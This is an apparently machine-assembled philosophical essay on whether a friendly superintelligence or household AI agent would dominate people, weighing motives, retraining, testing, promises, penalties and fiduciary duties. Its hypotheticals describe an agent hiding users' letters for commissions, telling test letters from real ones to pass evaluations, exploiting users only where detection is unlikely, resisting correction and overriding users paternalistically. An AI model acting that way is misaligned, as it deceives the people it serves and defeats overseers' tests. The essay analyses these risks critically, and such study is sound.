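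Almost everyone will prefer the second future, although it is the one where the system is humanity's master. Luck concludes that people should want a superintelligence that never acts against them for the wrong reasons, rather than one that can never act against them.

His preference is hard to dispute, but a republican can share it without giving up much. In the first future, humanity dominates any aliens it doesn't kill, so a republican who cares about everyone's freedom, not just human freedom, has a republican reason to want someone to stop the attack. The example shows that people shouldn't want to be free regardless of the harm to others. Republicans already believe this, since they think the law should restrain people who would dominate their neighbors.

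The comparison also depends on some generous assumptions. Suppose that *p* is the chance that people will attempt an atrocity that only an unchecked system could prevent, and that *A* is how bad the atrocity would be. Suppose that *q* is the chance that the system will wrongly stop people from doing something they are entitled to do, and that *W* is how bad that would be. Finally, let *D* be what people lose by living under such a system even if it never acts. They should then prefer it to a system that can't act against them if

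*p* × *A* > *q* × *W* + *D*

In Luck's story the atrocity is certain and the system makes no mistakes, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. The destruction of all other sentient life is so terrible that the second future would be better even if *D* were enormous. In real life nobody knows *p* or *q*, and a system that could stop any human project would make *W* very large. Sparrow and Luck agree that *D* is greater than zero but disagree about how much it would take to outweigh it. Two stories with the probabilities fixed in advance can't settle that disagreement.

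Luck also gives people only two systems to choose from, but Andrea's arrangement with Bob suggests a third. Before they became decadent, people could have told the system to stop them if they ever tried to attack anyone. The system would then be following their instructions when it stepped in. This helps up to a point, but Andrea can have her key back after twenty-four hours. If the decadent humans could likewise cancel their instruction by giving notice, they would give notice and then attack. If they couldn't cancel it, later generations would live under a restraint they had never chosen and could not lift. There may be no arrangement that reliably stops a whole species from doing wrong and also leaves it in control, so Luck has found a real conflict, even if it arises less often than he suggests.

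### Optimal freedom

Luck proposes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. The right kind of master would give them as much freedom as it could but keep the power to interfere when that was right. He doesn't expect it to interfere over minor wrongs. Stopping a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly would damage the parent's freedom more than it was worth, but stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette would clearly be right.

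The difficulty is in the phrase "as much freedom as it could". Suppose a superintelligence could interfere with anything anyone does but steps in only to stop atrocities. The woman with the household agent can renew her insurance, see her doctor and write to her friends without interference. By Berlin's measure she is almost completely free, but in Pettit's terms she only has latitude, because the superintelligence could stop her from doing any of these things if it chose. A master can make people freer in Pettit's sense only by having less power, not by interfering less.

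Luck points out that non-domination comes in degrees, of both intensity and extent, so it is coherent to want only some of it. But extent depends on which choices lie within the master's power. For the woman to be optimally free in the republican sense, the superintelligence would have to be able to stop a war but unable to interfere with her mail. Something other than its own good judgment would have to prevent it from interfering, and Sparrow doubts that anything could. If he is right, people could have an optimal amount of latitude under a friendly superintelligence and still have no republican freedom.

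### Parents and children

Luck also draws support for optimal freedom from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents are permitted to dominate their children to some extent. No law could remove every opportunity to treat a child arbitrarily without also preventing parents from caring for children properly and being close to them. For example, parents couldn't raise a child properly if they needed an official's approval to refuse a second biscuit. But Gheaus thinks children should grow up under the least dominating arrangement that still gives them the care and intimacy they need.

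Luck uses this only as an example of permissible domination, and it is a good one. He says that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he doesn't argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. But readers may still think that people would be to a superintelligence as children are to their parents, and that comparison fails in several ways.

A three-year-old needs a guardian because she can't cross a road or cook a meal safely, and she would need one even if all adults were stupid. Her parents' authority therefore rests on what she can't do, not on their being cleverer than she is. An ordinary adult doesn't become incompetent when someone far more intelligent is nearby. Rost makes a related point using what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing better entitles someone to give orders.

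A parent's power also ends when the child grows up. It is justified partly because it helps to produce an adult who no longer needs it and who can judge how her parents used it. The gap between people and a superintelligence would probably be permanent, and might well grow. During childhood, other adults can also notice abuse, and teachers, doctors and courts can overrule parents because they understand parenting about as well as the parents do. Nobody would understand a superintelligence's decisions well enough to overrule it in this way, except perhaps another superintelligence.

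Finally, Gheaus allows domination for the sake of the children subject to it, whereas the superintelligence in Luck's second future restrains people for the sake of others. The parent with the cigarette is the second kind of case, since the person who needs restraining is the one with too much power. In most countries the police can already stop him, under laws he can challenge in court. His case is a good argument for interfering with cruel parents, but it doesn't show that whoever interferes must be beyond anyone's control.

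### Which reasons are the right ones

If a master may interfere only for the right reasons, someone has to decide which reasons those are. Luck accepts that some cases will be borderline, but expects a superintelligence to judge where the line falls more accurately than people do. That may be true when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether a policy will cause a famine. But people also disagree about how much risk they may take with their own lives, or what they owe to animals, and it isn't clear that these disagreements come from a lack of intelligence.

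If people had the final say, the superintelligence would no longer be their master, but in Luck's second future they would have voted to carry on with the attack. His example therefore works only if the system decides. People would then have to trust that its reasons were good, and Luck gives them no way to check.

In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) argue that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. The second claim is easy to support, because people who didn't understand the system would have to take its goodness on faith and couldn't tell whether an intervention prevented an atrocity or only appeared to.

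The first half of the dilemma, where people do understand the system, is less obvious, since one might expect understanding to help. One worry is that the people who understood the system best would probably be its builders, who could shape its idea of a right reason to suit themselves. Everyone else would then have human masters as well. Another is that people who understood the system well enough to confirm that its reasons were good might also understand it well enough to bind it with rules, and it would then be hard to justify leaving it unchecked. Luck could reply that people might be able to check a decision without being able to enforce a limit. That seems right, so the dilemma damages his proposal more if people don't understand the system, which is also the more likely case.

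In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because the gods love it. The same question arises about a superintelligence that interferes only when it is right to do so. If its decisions are right because it made them, that condition rules out nothing. If it makes them because they are right, there is a standard that doesn't depend on the system, and people can reasonably ask to judge the system by it. Kaebnick's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* draws on Plato and a papal encyclical on AI to argue that blind acceptance is dangerous, and that the alternative is to understand AI and regulate it well.

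Luck clearly means the second answer, because he thinks some interventions would be wrong even if a superintelligence made them. But a standard is of little use to people who can't apply it. According to Rost, people could judge a superintelligence by its results only if their measures of success reflected what they cared about, and the system might be the only one able to tell whether they did. It could also influence the results by which people judged it. A central bank has some of the same advantages over the public, but outside economists can detect when it is wrong or misleading.

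### What the God parallel proves

The parallel with God shows that it is inconsistent to believe that people should never want a master, that God would be one, and that it would be good if God existed. A pro-theist holds the third belief and so has to give up one of the first two. This doesn't refute Sparrow, because an anti-theist can keep the first two and reject the third. Some people do object to God for exactly the reason that Sparrow objects to a friendly superintelligence.

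Pro-theists may also have reasons for their hope that don't apply to a machine. Many want God to exist because they want the dead to live again, or the universe to have a purpose. Luck leaves these reasons out when he reduces God to power, knowledge and goodness, and it is less obvious that anyone longs for a God with only those attributes. Someone could think it worth having a master to gain eternal life, but not to gain cheap energy and better medicine.

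God's goodness and a machine's friendliness also have different sources. On Swinburne's account, a God who wasn't good would be a contradiction, so the pro-theist who hopes for God runs no risk of getting a bad one. A superintelligence would be friendly only if engineers had succeeded at something difficult, and people would have to decide whether to switch it on before they could be sure it was friendly. Nobody chooses whether God exists, but the builders of a superintelligence would be choosing a master for everyone, and most people would have had no say.

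Luck adds that, by the same reasoning, people should hope there are no wise and benevolent aliens with the technology to interfere on Earth, and he finds that hope suspect. But the fault lies in the third premise, because people can be glad both that such aliens exist and that they live far away.

The parallel does show that Sparrow's conclusion depends on weighing the loss of freedom against other goods. "People should want to be free" can mean that freedom is one good among others, or that nothing else could make up for losing it. Luck has no reason to deny the first claim, but it shows only that a friendly superintelligence would have one serious drawback. Sparrow's conclusion does follow from the second, but that is no longer something nearly everybody believes. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards the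 prospect as a threat. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. He says only that if it were, he hopes he wouldn't begrudge its existence.

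## Whether built-in good motives count as a check on power

Luck's hopes for a friendly superintelligence depend on its having the right motives, much as a slave's hopes depend on having a kind master. Earlier republicans thought a master's kindness did not make a slave free. Algernon Sidney wrote in the seventeenth century that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) cites this remark alongside a similar one by Richard Price.

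Sidney and Price had in mind human masters, who can change. The gentlest man in the world may start drinking or fall into debt. Engineers might be able to build an artificial agent that never changes for the worse, and then one reason for distrusting good motives would no longer apply.

Suppose the developer of the household agent says that it has no wish to exploit the woman it works for. This could mean three things:

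- Goodwill: the agent does not want to exploit her.
- Steadfastness: it would not come to want to under a wide range of conditions, for instance if she insulted it or if an insurer offered its developer a large commission.
- Incapacity: it cannot want to, whatever happens.

A kindly master has goodwill, but nobody knows how he would behave if he were ruined. Someone who has stayed honest through war and poverty has shown some steadfastness. An incapacity to do wrong is harder to find in people, and it is unclear whether any good motive amounts to one.

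Republicans judge domination by whether an agent would succeed in interfering if it wanted to. Goodwill, steadfastness and an incapacity to want to interfere affect only how likely that desire is, so one would expect republicans to dismiss all three as checks on power. But Pettit makes an exception for something close to incapacity.

### Why a conscience is not a check

In a 2012 passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit says that a man who thinks it wrong to interfere with you may still come to prefer interfering, out of weakness or malice, and that only "external checks" can contain his power. These checks remove the option of interfering, replace it with a different one or put it "cognitively off the menu".

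If the post office sent the woman a photograph of every envelope, the agent could no longer hide a letter without her knowing. If an inspector would shut the agent down for hiding one, the agent would face a penalty for doing so. It is less obvious what would keep the agent from even considering an option, but perhaps ordinary practice can, as few shop assistants ever consider locking a customer in.

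In Simpson's drinks cupboard example, the keyholder may refuse to give the owner the key because she told him to, because she irritates him, or because he thinks he knows what is best for her. She controls what he does only in the first case. In the other two he dominates her, even if he means well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Lovett denied in 2010 that self-restraint by the powerful can even reduce domination. The same entry offers a possible reason, based on the philosopher McCammon's idea of "deliberatively isolated" power. A has such power over B if he alone decides whether and how to harass her, limited only by his own view of what he should do. If the law then lets A put B in the stocks but forbids him to whip her, his judgment no longer settles everything. A strict conscience doesn't have this effect, because A is still the only person who consults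 it.

One objection is that outside checks rely on good motives too, since a court protects nobody unless judges and police officers want to enforce the law. Simpson defends the traditional republican view that freedom requires civic virtue, and argues that Pettit can't consistently accept it, because people would then depend on the virtue of others. Simpson is probably right that everyone relies on somebody's good motives, but it matters whose they are. An honest judge gives a tenant protection that her landlord's honesty alone does not, because both the judge and the landlord would have to become dishonest before the landlord could mistreat her with impunity. If an agent goes wrong one time in 100 and its inspector fails one time in 100, a wrong goes unnoticed only about one time in 10,000, assuming the two failures are unrelated. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the inspector is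 another copy of the same model.

Penalties also depend on the motives of those they are meant to restrain, because fines and disgrace deter only those who mind losing money or being shunned. An artificial agent has no savings, and it may not care about its reputation or about being shut down unless someone has trained it to care. So either its training has to provide some of the restraint that fear of the law provides in people, or the penalty has to fall on the developer, who minds losing money.

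Lovett's denial is probably too strong. Pettit's 2024 list of what makes domination worse includes how pleasant the power holder would find interfering, which is a fact about motives. By that standard, a slave whose master would be sickened by using the whip is somewhat less dominated than one whose master would enjoy it.

Motives also matter for reasons other than freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Melvin Rogers's work on Black American republicans such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who wanted white Americans to change their attitudes as well as their laws. Rogers argues that outside checks may be enough where people already accept that the slave is fully human, but cannot by themselves correct the belief that he is not. Likewise, the woman might reasonably prefer an agent that treats her wishes as important, even if a good lock on her mail would keep her just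 as safe.

An agent's power is checked only if something besides its own will would stop it now, regardless of where that will came from. Republicans don't count a slave owner's good upbringing as a check on his power, even if his parents made him kind. For the same reason, an agent's motives are not an outside check just because engineers put them there, though a developer could argue that they are.

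### Obstacles inside the will

Pettit makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives deep-seated neuroses as his example from 2012, and Simpson cites an earlier version that mentions phobias. Suppose a landlord is so afraid of confined spaces that he can't enter the cellar where the valve for his tenant's heating is, and nobody will go down for him. He may set out to cut off her heating, but he turns back at the stairs. The tenant doesn't depend on his goodwill, because his fear would stop him even if he hated her.

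By Robert Sparrow's test for domination, which Luck quotes, a friendly machine would still dominate people as long as it could "eat" them if it wanted to. The landlord's phobia would stop him from cutting off the heating even if he wanted to, so by this test he lacks that power. An agent that never wants to hide letters still has the power to hide them, because it could do so if it wanted to. The test therefore counts a phobia as a limit on power, but not the absence of a desire. This is a natural way to read Pettit's exception, but it leaves unclear what "wanting" means.

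The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases where people can't bring themselves to do something although they have the strength and skill to do it. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other. Unlike someone with a phobia, Luther approved of what held him back and didn't want to be rid of it. Another is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she can't go through with it, though she hasn't reconsidered her reasons.

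The mother did want to give up her child, in that she had decided to, but she still couldn't. Like the landlord's fear, her love constrained her even against her own judgment. Luther's judgment and will, however, agreed. If he had become convinced that his opponents were right, he might well have recanted. So an inability to will something takes away a power only if the inability would persist after the agent changed its mind about what it ought to do. Otherwise, the agent is steadfast but still has the power.

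The household agent could be like either of them. It would have an incapacity like the mother's if it concluded that hiding offers would be best, planned to hide them, and still passed on every letter because it could not carry out the plan. But if it passes on letters because it thinks the woman it serves ought to see them, a forged note from her doctor saying that financial worries could kill her might be enough to make it stop.

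A test that Simpson takes from Niko Kolodny shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent that can't will to interfere with people still has power over them. To test whether B has power over A, we imagine that B wills to interfere with A, keep everything else the same as far as possible, including everyone else's will, and ask whether B interferes. This is easy to imagine with a human master, since only his mood has to change. With an agent that can't form the will to interfere, we seem to be imagining a different agent. Similarly, a man with no legs could chase me if he had legs, but that doesn't give him the power to chase me.

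An agent that seems unable to form a desire might lack the capacity for it, or might just be in a long-lasting state that could change. We can usually tell which is true of a person, but it is harder with a neural network, because training stores skills and motives together in one large set of numbers. Adding the missing desire might require rebuilding most of the system or only a small adjustment, and nobody can settle which by philosophical argument.

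### Whether an agent with fixed desires is still an agent

Sparrow accepts that people would remain free if a friendly superintelligence could not act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such a system. Luck explains that Sparrow also doubts that a system with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore that it would be genuinely intelligent.

Luck replies that decent people have such limits too. You probably can't form a desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and you are still an agent. He concedes that this is only one desire, and a system unable to form a great many might be different. But on Swinburne's account God can't have any immoral or irrational desires, and philosophers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent.

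This is a good reply, and Sparrow's doubt wouldn't help his argument much even if it were correct. Republicans hold that only agents can dominate. If a system stopped being an agent once its desires were fixed, it couldn't dominate anyone, and people would only have to worry about whoever controlled it.

More seriously, an agent that can't want to exploit the woman may still want to interfere with her. Suppose it hides a brochure for a cruise because it has decided that she can't afford to go. She has lost an option without hearing about it, but this isn't exploitation, because nobody profits. Luck quotes Pettit's view that someone who imposes his own interpretation of your interests on you is acting paternalistically, and that this is "an exemplar of domination". The same problem arises with God, who could never want to do wrong but could still flood the world if he judged that to be right.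 A fixed desire to do people good might therefore rule out exploitation without ruling out domination. To remove domination in this way, engineers would have to make the agent unable to want to override the woman, even for her own benefit.

It is hard to say exactly what an agent that could never want to override its user would be like. Suppose a woman asks it to sort her mail and throw away the junk. It has to leave some things out, and a brochure for a cruise may well be junk. Whether throwing the brochure away follows her instructions or overrides them depends on what she would say if the agent asked her. The agent has to guess her answer, and it would sometimes guess wrong even though it could never want to override her.

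Pettit says that a master compromises people's freedom, while poverty and illness only condition it, limiting what people can do without putting them under anyone's power. Honest mistakes about which letters are junk would also only condition the woman's freedom. She would still miss some letters she wanted, but she would have no master to please.

### Whoever can retrain the agent

Suppose the engineers succeed, and the household agent can't want to override the woman. The developer can still retrain it. Her position is like that of a slave whose owner can't bring himself to hurt anyone. The owner's brother has a drug that would remove that scruple and make the owner obey him, so the slave is at the brother's mercy, even if no longer at the owner's.

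Pettit's distinction between power that someone already has and power that someone might acquire explains this result. If the agent can't want to interfere, it has no power over the woman, although it might acquire some. The developer already has power over her, because it can retrain the agent to interfere whenever it chooses, and the agent's good motives would only delay this.

The harder retraining is, the more this delay protects her. Simpson quotes Pettit's requirement that a capacity to interfere be "more or less ready to be exercised", so nobody dominates you merely because he might one day develop superhuman powers. If retraining took a large team several months, and outsiders were likely to notice, the developer's power would be less ready to be exercised than a slave owner's. But a developer may not need to retrain the agent. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a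 written instruction was enough to make the chatbots push sponsored books. An agent's good motives offer little protection against whoever writes its instructions if an instruction can override them.

The developer could try to give up this power by making the agent impossible to retrain. But then nobody could correct its motives if they turned out to be slightly wrong, and the woman would be stuck with its idea of junk for as long as she kept it. An agent as attached to its motives as Luther was to his convictions might also resist correction. Better motives would make mistakes rarer, but either somebody could still change those motives, and would therefore have power over her, or nobody could correct the mistakes that remained.

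### Finding out what an agent's motives are

Pettit holds that people can be secure from interference without knowing it. If the household agent can't have a motive to override the woman, and nobody can retrain or instruct it to do so, then she is free of its power even if she can't prove it. But people lose their motive for fear or deference only if they know they are secure. If she can't tell whether her agent's goodwill is permanent or temporary, she still has a motive to be careful about how she complains.

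She won't learn much from her own experience, because she sees only the letters the agent passes on, and one that hides one letter in 500 looks the same to her as one that hides none. She could ask a human secretary's former employers about him, but for information about the agent she mostly has to rely on the company that sells it.

The company can run tests, but tests have limits. Suppose it gives the agent 3,000 test letters and the agent passes on all of them. If the agent hides each letter with probability *p*, its chance of a clean result is

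(1 − *p*)^3000

When *p* is 1 in 1,000, the agent has about a 5% chance of passing the test. By the usual statistical standard, passing rules out only rates higher than 1 in 1,000. If a million customers are each sent 300 letters a year, an agent that hides letters at that rate will hide about 300,000 a year.

A larger test would rule out lower rates of bad behavior, but only if the real letters resemble the test letters. An agent that can tell them apart could pass a test of any size and still behave badly with the real ones.

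Ordinary tests can provide evidence that a system means well, and tests that include insults, bribes and forged notes can provide some evidence that it will continue to mean well under pressure. But good behavior can't prove that a system is incapable of exploiting people, because it may be able to do something it has never done. To prove that, researchers would have to understand how the numbers inside the model produce its motives, and they currently can't fully trace how a large language model produces even a single answer.

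Tests can much more easily show that a model is unreliable. Suppose a developer's tests find that a new model sometimes does things nobody authorized, and the developer decides not to release it. The model's training has failed to keep it within the developer's limits, even if it had no bad motives and exploited no one. Withholding the model protects the public from it, but the decision is still the developer's, as a decision to release it would have been.

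## What a pledge not to exploit can and cannot do

The woman with the household agent can't inspect its motives, and its developer can't prove with tests that those motives are good. The developer might instead offer her a pledge not to exploit her. The pledge might appear in the terms she accepts when she signs up, or the agent might tell her that it would never take advantage of her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that we object to slave owners and tyrants even when they promise to use their power gently. We want them to lose that power. Most people would still rather have such a promise than not.

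### What a promise adds

Suppose the developer tells the woman that its agent will pass on every insurer's offer. This could be a prediction, a statement of what the company intends, or a promise. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, explains the difference with a story about an anti-war demonstration. An organizer has hired a coach, and on Friday a friend tells her that he will probably come and that she should save him a seat. He must be sincere, have good grounds for his prediction, and warn her if it is about to turn out wrong. But he doesn't owe her his presence, so if Saturday's newspaper convinces him that the war is justified, he can call her and stay at home. If he had promised, he would still have to come unless she let him off.

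Similarly, a company that has promised its customers that its agent will behave in a certain way needs their consent to change that behavior, whereas a company that has only predicted the behavior can change it and notify them by e-mail.

Philosophers disagree about why promises have this extra force. T. M. Scanlon traces it to people's interest in being assured of what others will do, even when they could do nothing to prepare for it. On his principle, if I deliberately lead you to expect me to do something, knowing that you want to be sure I will, and we both know what I am doing, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. On this account, breaking a promise is similar to lying.

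Owens objects that a prediction can be just as reassuring as a promise. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor expects a vaccine to keep me in bed all weekend. You may feel surer of my absence than if you relied on my fickle intentions. But if the doctor is wrong, I am still free to go, though perhaps I should warn you, whereas I would not be free to go if I had promised to stay away. He concludes that people who ask for promises often want authority as well as information. If I promise you a lift home, you gain the right to decide whether I must drive you, and you can insist for good reasons or bad.

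The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) entry describes another difficulty for Scanlon, which he discussed himself. A "profligate pal" has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more. If a promise binds only because it creates an expectation, his new promises don't bind him. Likewise, a company that had broken many pledges would owe its customers nothing when it made another, which can't be right. On Owens's account, the woman acquires her right whether or not she expects the company to respect it. She surely wants assurance from a pledge, among other things, but she shouldn't lose her claim because she has good reason to doubt the company.

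On both accounts, she can demand that the agent pass on the offers, and she doesn't have to show that hiding one would harm her. If she is tired of insurance, she can release the company from its promise until spring, and nobody wrongs her by holding the letters back. If the agent hides a letter without her permission, she can complain that the company broke its word to her specifically. For once, she has authority over the developer. But that authority depends on her using it freely. An agent that argues well could talk her into releasing the company, and a release that it obtained by deceiving her shouldn't count.

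### The power that remains

Molina (2020), in *Promises, Rights, and Deontic Control*, argues that a promise gives its recipient a full range of control over the other party's obligation. Republicans, however, care about control over what the other party does. Owens says that control over the obligation doesn't guarantee control over the action. He compares the recipient of a promise to a smoker who insists that the choice to smoke is his own but doubts that he could stick to a decision to stop. Likewise, the woman can have the right to decide what happens to her mail while something else determines what actually happens to it.

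The main republican objection to relying on pledges is that a promise gives its maker a new obligation without reducing his power. A master who swears never to whip his slave can still do so, though the slave would then have the broken oath as a further complaint.

But republicans can't dismiss promises entirely, because their own favorite example may depend on one. In the drinks cupboard story, Andrea controls what Bob does with her key, and we naturally imagine that she got him to promise to follow her instructions. If promises never helped to check anyone's power, Bob would dominate her for as long as he had the key. The best reply is that Andrea has more than his word. She will know by the next evening if he has broken his promise, she can call a locksmith, and he would lose a friend. The promise settles what Bob is supposed to do, and these other facts give her some power over him if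 he doesn't do it. When an agent hides a letter, the woman may have nothing comparable.

A pledge might achieve more for someone who objects to being ranked below another. Pettit observes that on Niko Kolodny's account of subordination, a stronger party can apparently stop subordinating a weaker one by refusing to exercise or endorse its power. Refusing doesn't end domination, because the stronger party still has the power. But Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can subordinate or be subordinated, so his account doesn't directly apply to a company or its software.

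Republicans also object that the pledge covers only exploitation. An agent that hides a cruise brochure because it has decided that the woman can't afford the trip isn't exploiting her, so the developer has kept its pledge.

A pledge that the agent will always act in her best interests might make matters worse, since it would invite this kind of interference. A pledge to follow her instructions, and to ask when they are unclear, would answer the objection more directly, though it would still be only a pledge.

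### From bare word to reputation

How much a pledge protects someone depends on what would happen if its maker broke it. Thomas Hobbes thought "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and avarice unless people fear a power that can compel them to keep their word (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is doubtful as a theory of obligation, because it seems to excuse people from promises they could safely break, but it is more persuasive as advice to the weaker party. An unenforced pledge is only as reliable as the character of whoever makes it, so when an artificial agent trained not to exploit people also pledges not to, the pledge adds no check on its power.

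Most companies also have a reputation to protect. Pettit thinks the fear of disgrace restrains many powerful people well enough. For a company, that fear is mostly the fear of losing customers.

Suppose the developer can make $100 by hiding one letter. The woman is worth $10 a month to it, and each month there is a 95% chance that she will stay for another. The developer can expect her to stay for 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 more months, which are worth $190. If she were certain to discover the hidden letter and leave, hiding it wouldn't pay. If she has only a one in five chance of discovering it, the developer can expect to lose 0.2 × $190 = $38, so hiding the letter is profitable.

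The company would lose much more if she told the newspapers and its other customers left too. But a company can protect its reputation by concealing its wrongs as well as by avoiding them. Its concern for its reputation also does little for a customer who has nowhere better to go. If she can't manage without an agent and all the others take commissions, she may stay even after she finds the letter.

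### When a penalty deters

A pledge with a penalty attached is stronger. Medieval writers recognized something like this in oaths. Aquinas distinguished an oath that simply calls on God as a witness from one in which the swearer also invites God to punish him if he is lying. God would be a very effective enforcer, since nothing is hidden from him. Human enforcers miss things, so a penalty deters someone who cares only about profit when

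chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the pledge

Suppose again that hiding a letter earns the developer $100, and that the penalty if caught is $1,000. Hiding the letter then pays only if the chance of detection is below 0.1. At a chance of 0.2, the expected penalty is $200, which is more than the developer gains, while at 0.05 it is only $50.

A capability gap (a difference in knowledge, speed and skill between an agent and the people it serves) can reduce the chance of detection even if the law stays the same. To catch whoever hid a letter, somebody has to notice that it is missing, trace it to the person or system that handled it, and show that losing it wasn't an honest mistake. The invented figures below illustrate how modest differences multiply.

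| | Human secretary | Highly capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices that the letter is missing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| They trace it to whoever handled the mail | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They can show that it was no honest mistake | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of detection | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The agent does better at the first stage because it knows which offers she is unlikely to hear about elsewhere. It does better at the last stage because it can give a plausible reason for classifying almost anything as junk. Even when the gain and the penalty are the same, the law deters a dishonest secretary but not a developer with a dishonest agent.

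Legislators could respond by raising the penalty. For a letter worth $100, it would have to exceed $2,000 at a detection rate of 0.05 and $100,000 at a rate of 0.001. Courts may hesitate to impose such sums for what might have been a sorting error, and raising the penalty beyond what a company can pay does not deter it further.

The average chance of detection can also mislead. Suppose insurers send the woman 100 offers. Twenty come from firms that always telephone afterwards, so she would discover if those were missing, but she would never learn about the other 80. The average chance of detection is 0.2, which is enough to deter anyone who can't tell the two groups apart. An agent that can tell them apart will forward the 20 and hide the 80, and no penalty will deter its developer. This ability to exploit people only when they won't find out is the more serious effect of a capability gap.

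Scale has the opposite effect if the agent can't choose so well. Suppose a developer's agents hide 50 letters, each with an independent 0.05 chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If that discovery led investigators to the rest, the expected penalty would be about 0.92 × 50 × $1,000 = $46,000, against a gain of $5,000. Investigators have more reason to keep looking after catching one copy of a widely used model than after catching one secretary, because other copies may well have done the same. But they would need reliable records, which the agents themselves may keep.

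### A duty of loyalty

Clients of lawyers and trustees have always had this problem, because they can't easily judge the work they are paying for. The law responds in part by making lawyers and trustees fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, proposes extending similar duties to companies that deploy AI systems, and in some sense to the systems themselves.

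She draws on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who finds four features in all fiduciary relationships. The fiduciary offers a useful service that usually takes expertise. Clients have to entrust it with property or power. Doing so exposes them to risk, and monitoring the fiduciary would be too burdensome for them. The household agent's service has all four features. Lawmakers would therefore be imposing the duty in the kind of relationship where breaches are hard to detect.

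The duty of loyalty consists of several rules. The no-conflict rule concerns conflicts between the fiduciary's own interests and its duty to the client. A companion rule covers conflicts between that duty and the interests of other parties, which would matter if the developer's agents also worked for the insurer. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary can't keep money it makes from a conflicted transaction.

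The no-conflict rule is very useful here because it makes breaches easier to detect. If the developer agrees to take commissions from an insurer, it has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, whether or not its agent ever hides a letter. An investigator can look for the contract or the payments instead of reconstructing what happened to one piece of mail. Those are much harder to explain away as a sorting error than a missing letter is.

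The no-profit rule is weaker on its own. If the developer only has to return its $100 when caught, and the chance of being caught is 0.05, it expects to keep $95. Unless detection is certain, breaking the rule has a positive expected return, so the rule needs a further penalty to deter anyone.

Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, but it mostly concerns harm. Boine uses an example from Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards to show why the duty of loyalty covers more. The retailer Target found that pregnant customers disliked coupons that revealed it had worked out they were pregnant. It began to hide those coupons among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses, so that the women would use them and become regular customers. Hartzog and Richards think this was legal and breached no duty of care but was clearly disloyal. A household agent would be similarly disloyal if it described the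 cheaper insurance policy accurately but as dully as possible.

Even this duty doesn't settle the case of the hidden cruise brochure. In Boine's summary, good faith requires a fiduciary to do what it perceives to be in the client's best interests, and the agent did that when it hid the brochure. The duty to disclose relevant information protects the woman better, because she can argue that the brochure was relevant and that the agent didn't show it to her. A law that emphasized loyalty and neglected disclosure might protect her from self-serving agents but encourage paternalistic ones.

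Boine also suggests that loyalty in an AI system means sharing the goals of the person it serves. That is a good motive, but it doesn't provide compensation if the system is disloyal. A duty of loyalty can carry a penalty only if the developer owes it.

### Giving up the capacity

A developer could go further and remove the agent's capacity to hide letters, for instance by letting it label her mail but not delete or conceal it. The developer would then have to show that the agent can't hide letters, and would hardly need to promise that it won't. Republicans would count this as a real reduction in the agent's power.

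But if the developer can restore the missing function in an update, it has only replaced a pledge not to hide letters with a pledge not to restore the ability to hide them. That is an improvement if an update is easier to detect than a missing letter, but she is fully protected only when somebody other than the developer can prevent the update. Removing the ability also means the agent can't filter out her junk mail. A promise is more flexible, since she can release the agent from it one letter at a time.

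### Whether an artificial agent can promise

The agent may offer the woman a pledge of its own. Owens thinks nobody can promise by accident, because to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation. In an example he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes through what he believes is a wedding rehearsal, with a former girlfriend standing in for his fiancée, but the ceremony is real. Although the man has said all the words, he isn't morally obliged to give up his fiancée, because he never meant to bind himself to the other woman.

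A language model that writes "I promise" may be in the same position as this man, or in a worse one if it can't intend to bind itself to anything. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah held that a promise is valid if others can reasonably take someone's behavior as showing an intention to be bound. On his view, a machine might promise fairly easily. Scanlon's principle falls in between. The agent doesn't have to intend to take on an obligation, but it must know that the woman wants assurance and aim to provide it. An agent that can dominate her must already represent her wishes and its own power over her, so it might well meet this requirement too.

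Even if the agent can promise, it is unclear what has made the promise. The developer may replace a model days after it makes one. The new model could inherit a record of the promise, much as a new manager inherits a firm's contracts, but we would normally say that the firm made those contracts. The agent also cannot guarantee that it will keep its promise, since the developer can rewrite its instructions.

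It makes sense to treat the agent's promise as the developer's, because the company lasts longer than any one model, controls the instructions, and has money to lose. The company might try to avoid being bound by stating in its terms that nothing the agent says is a commitment. Owens's account suggests that this would only partly work. People can prevent a statement from being a promise by adding that they aren't promising, but they still have a duty not to mislead unless they withdraw or weaken the statement itself. If the agent tells the woman that it passes on every offer and the company knows that it doesn't, the disclaimer doesn't excuse the company.

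### Bargains with systems that could break them

So far, the developer has been the party with something to lose. If AI systems became capable enough to act independently of their developers, people would need a way to make agreements with the systems themselves.

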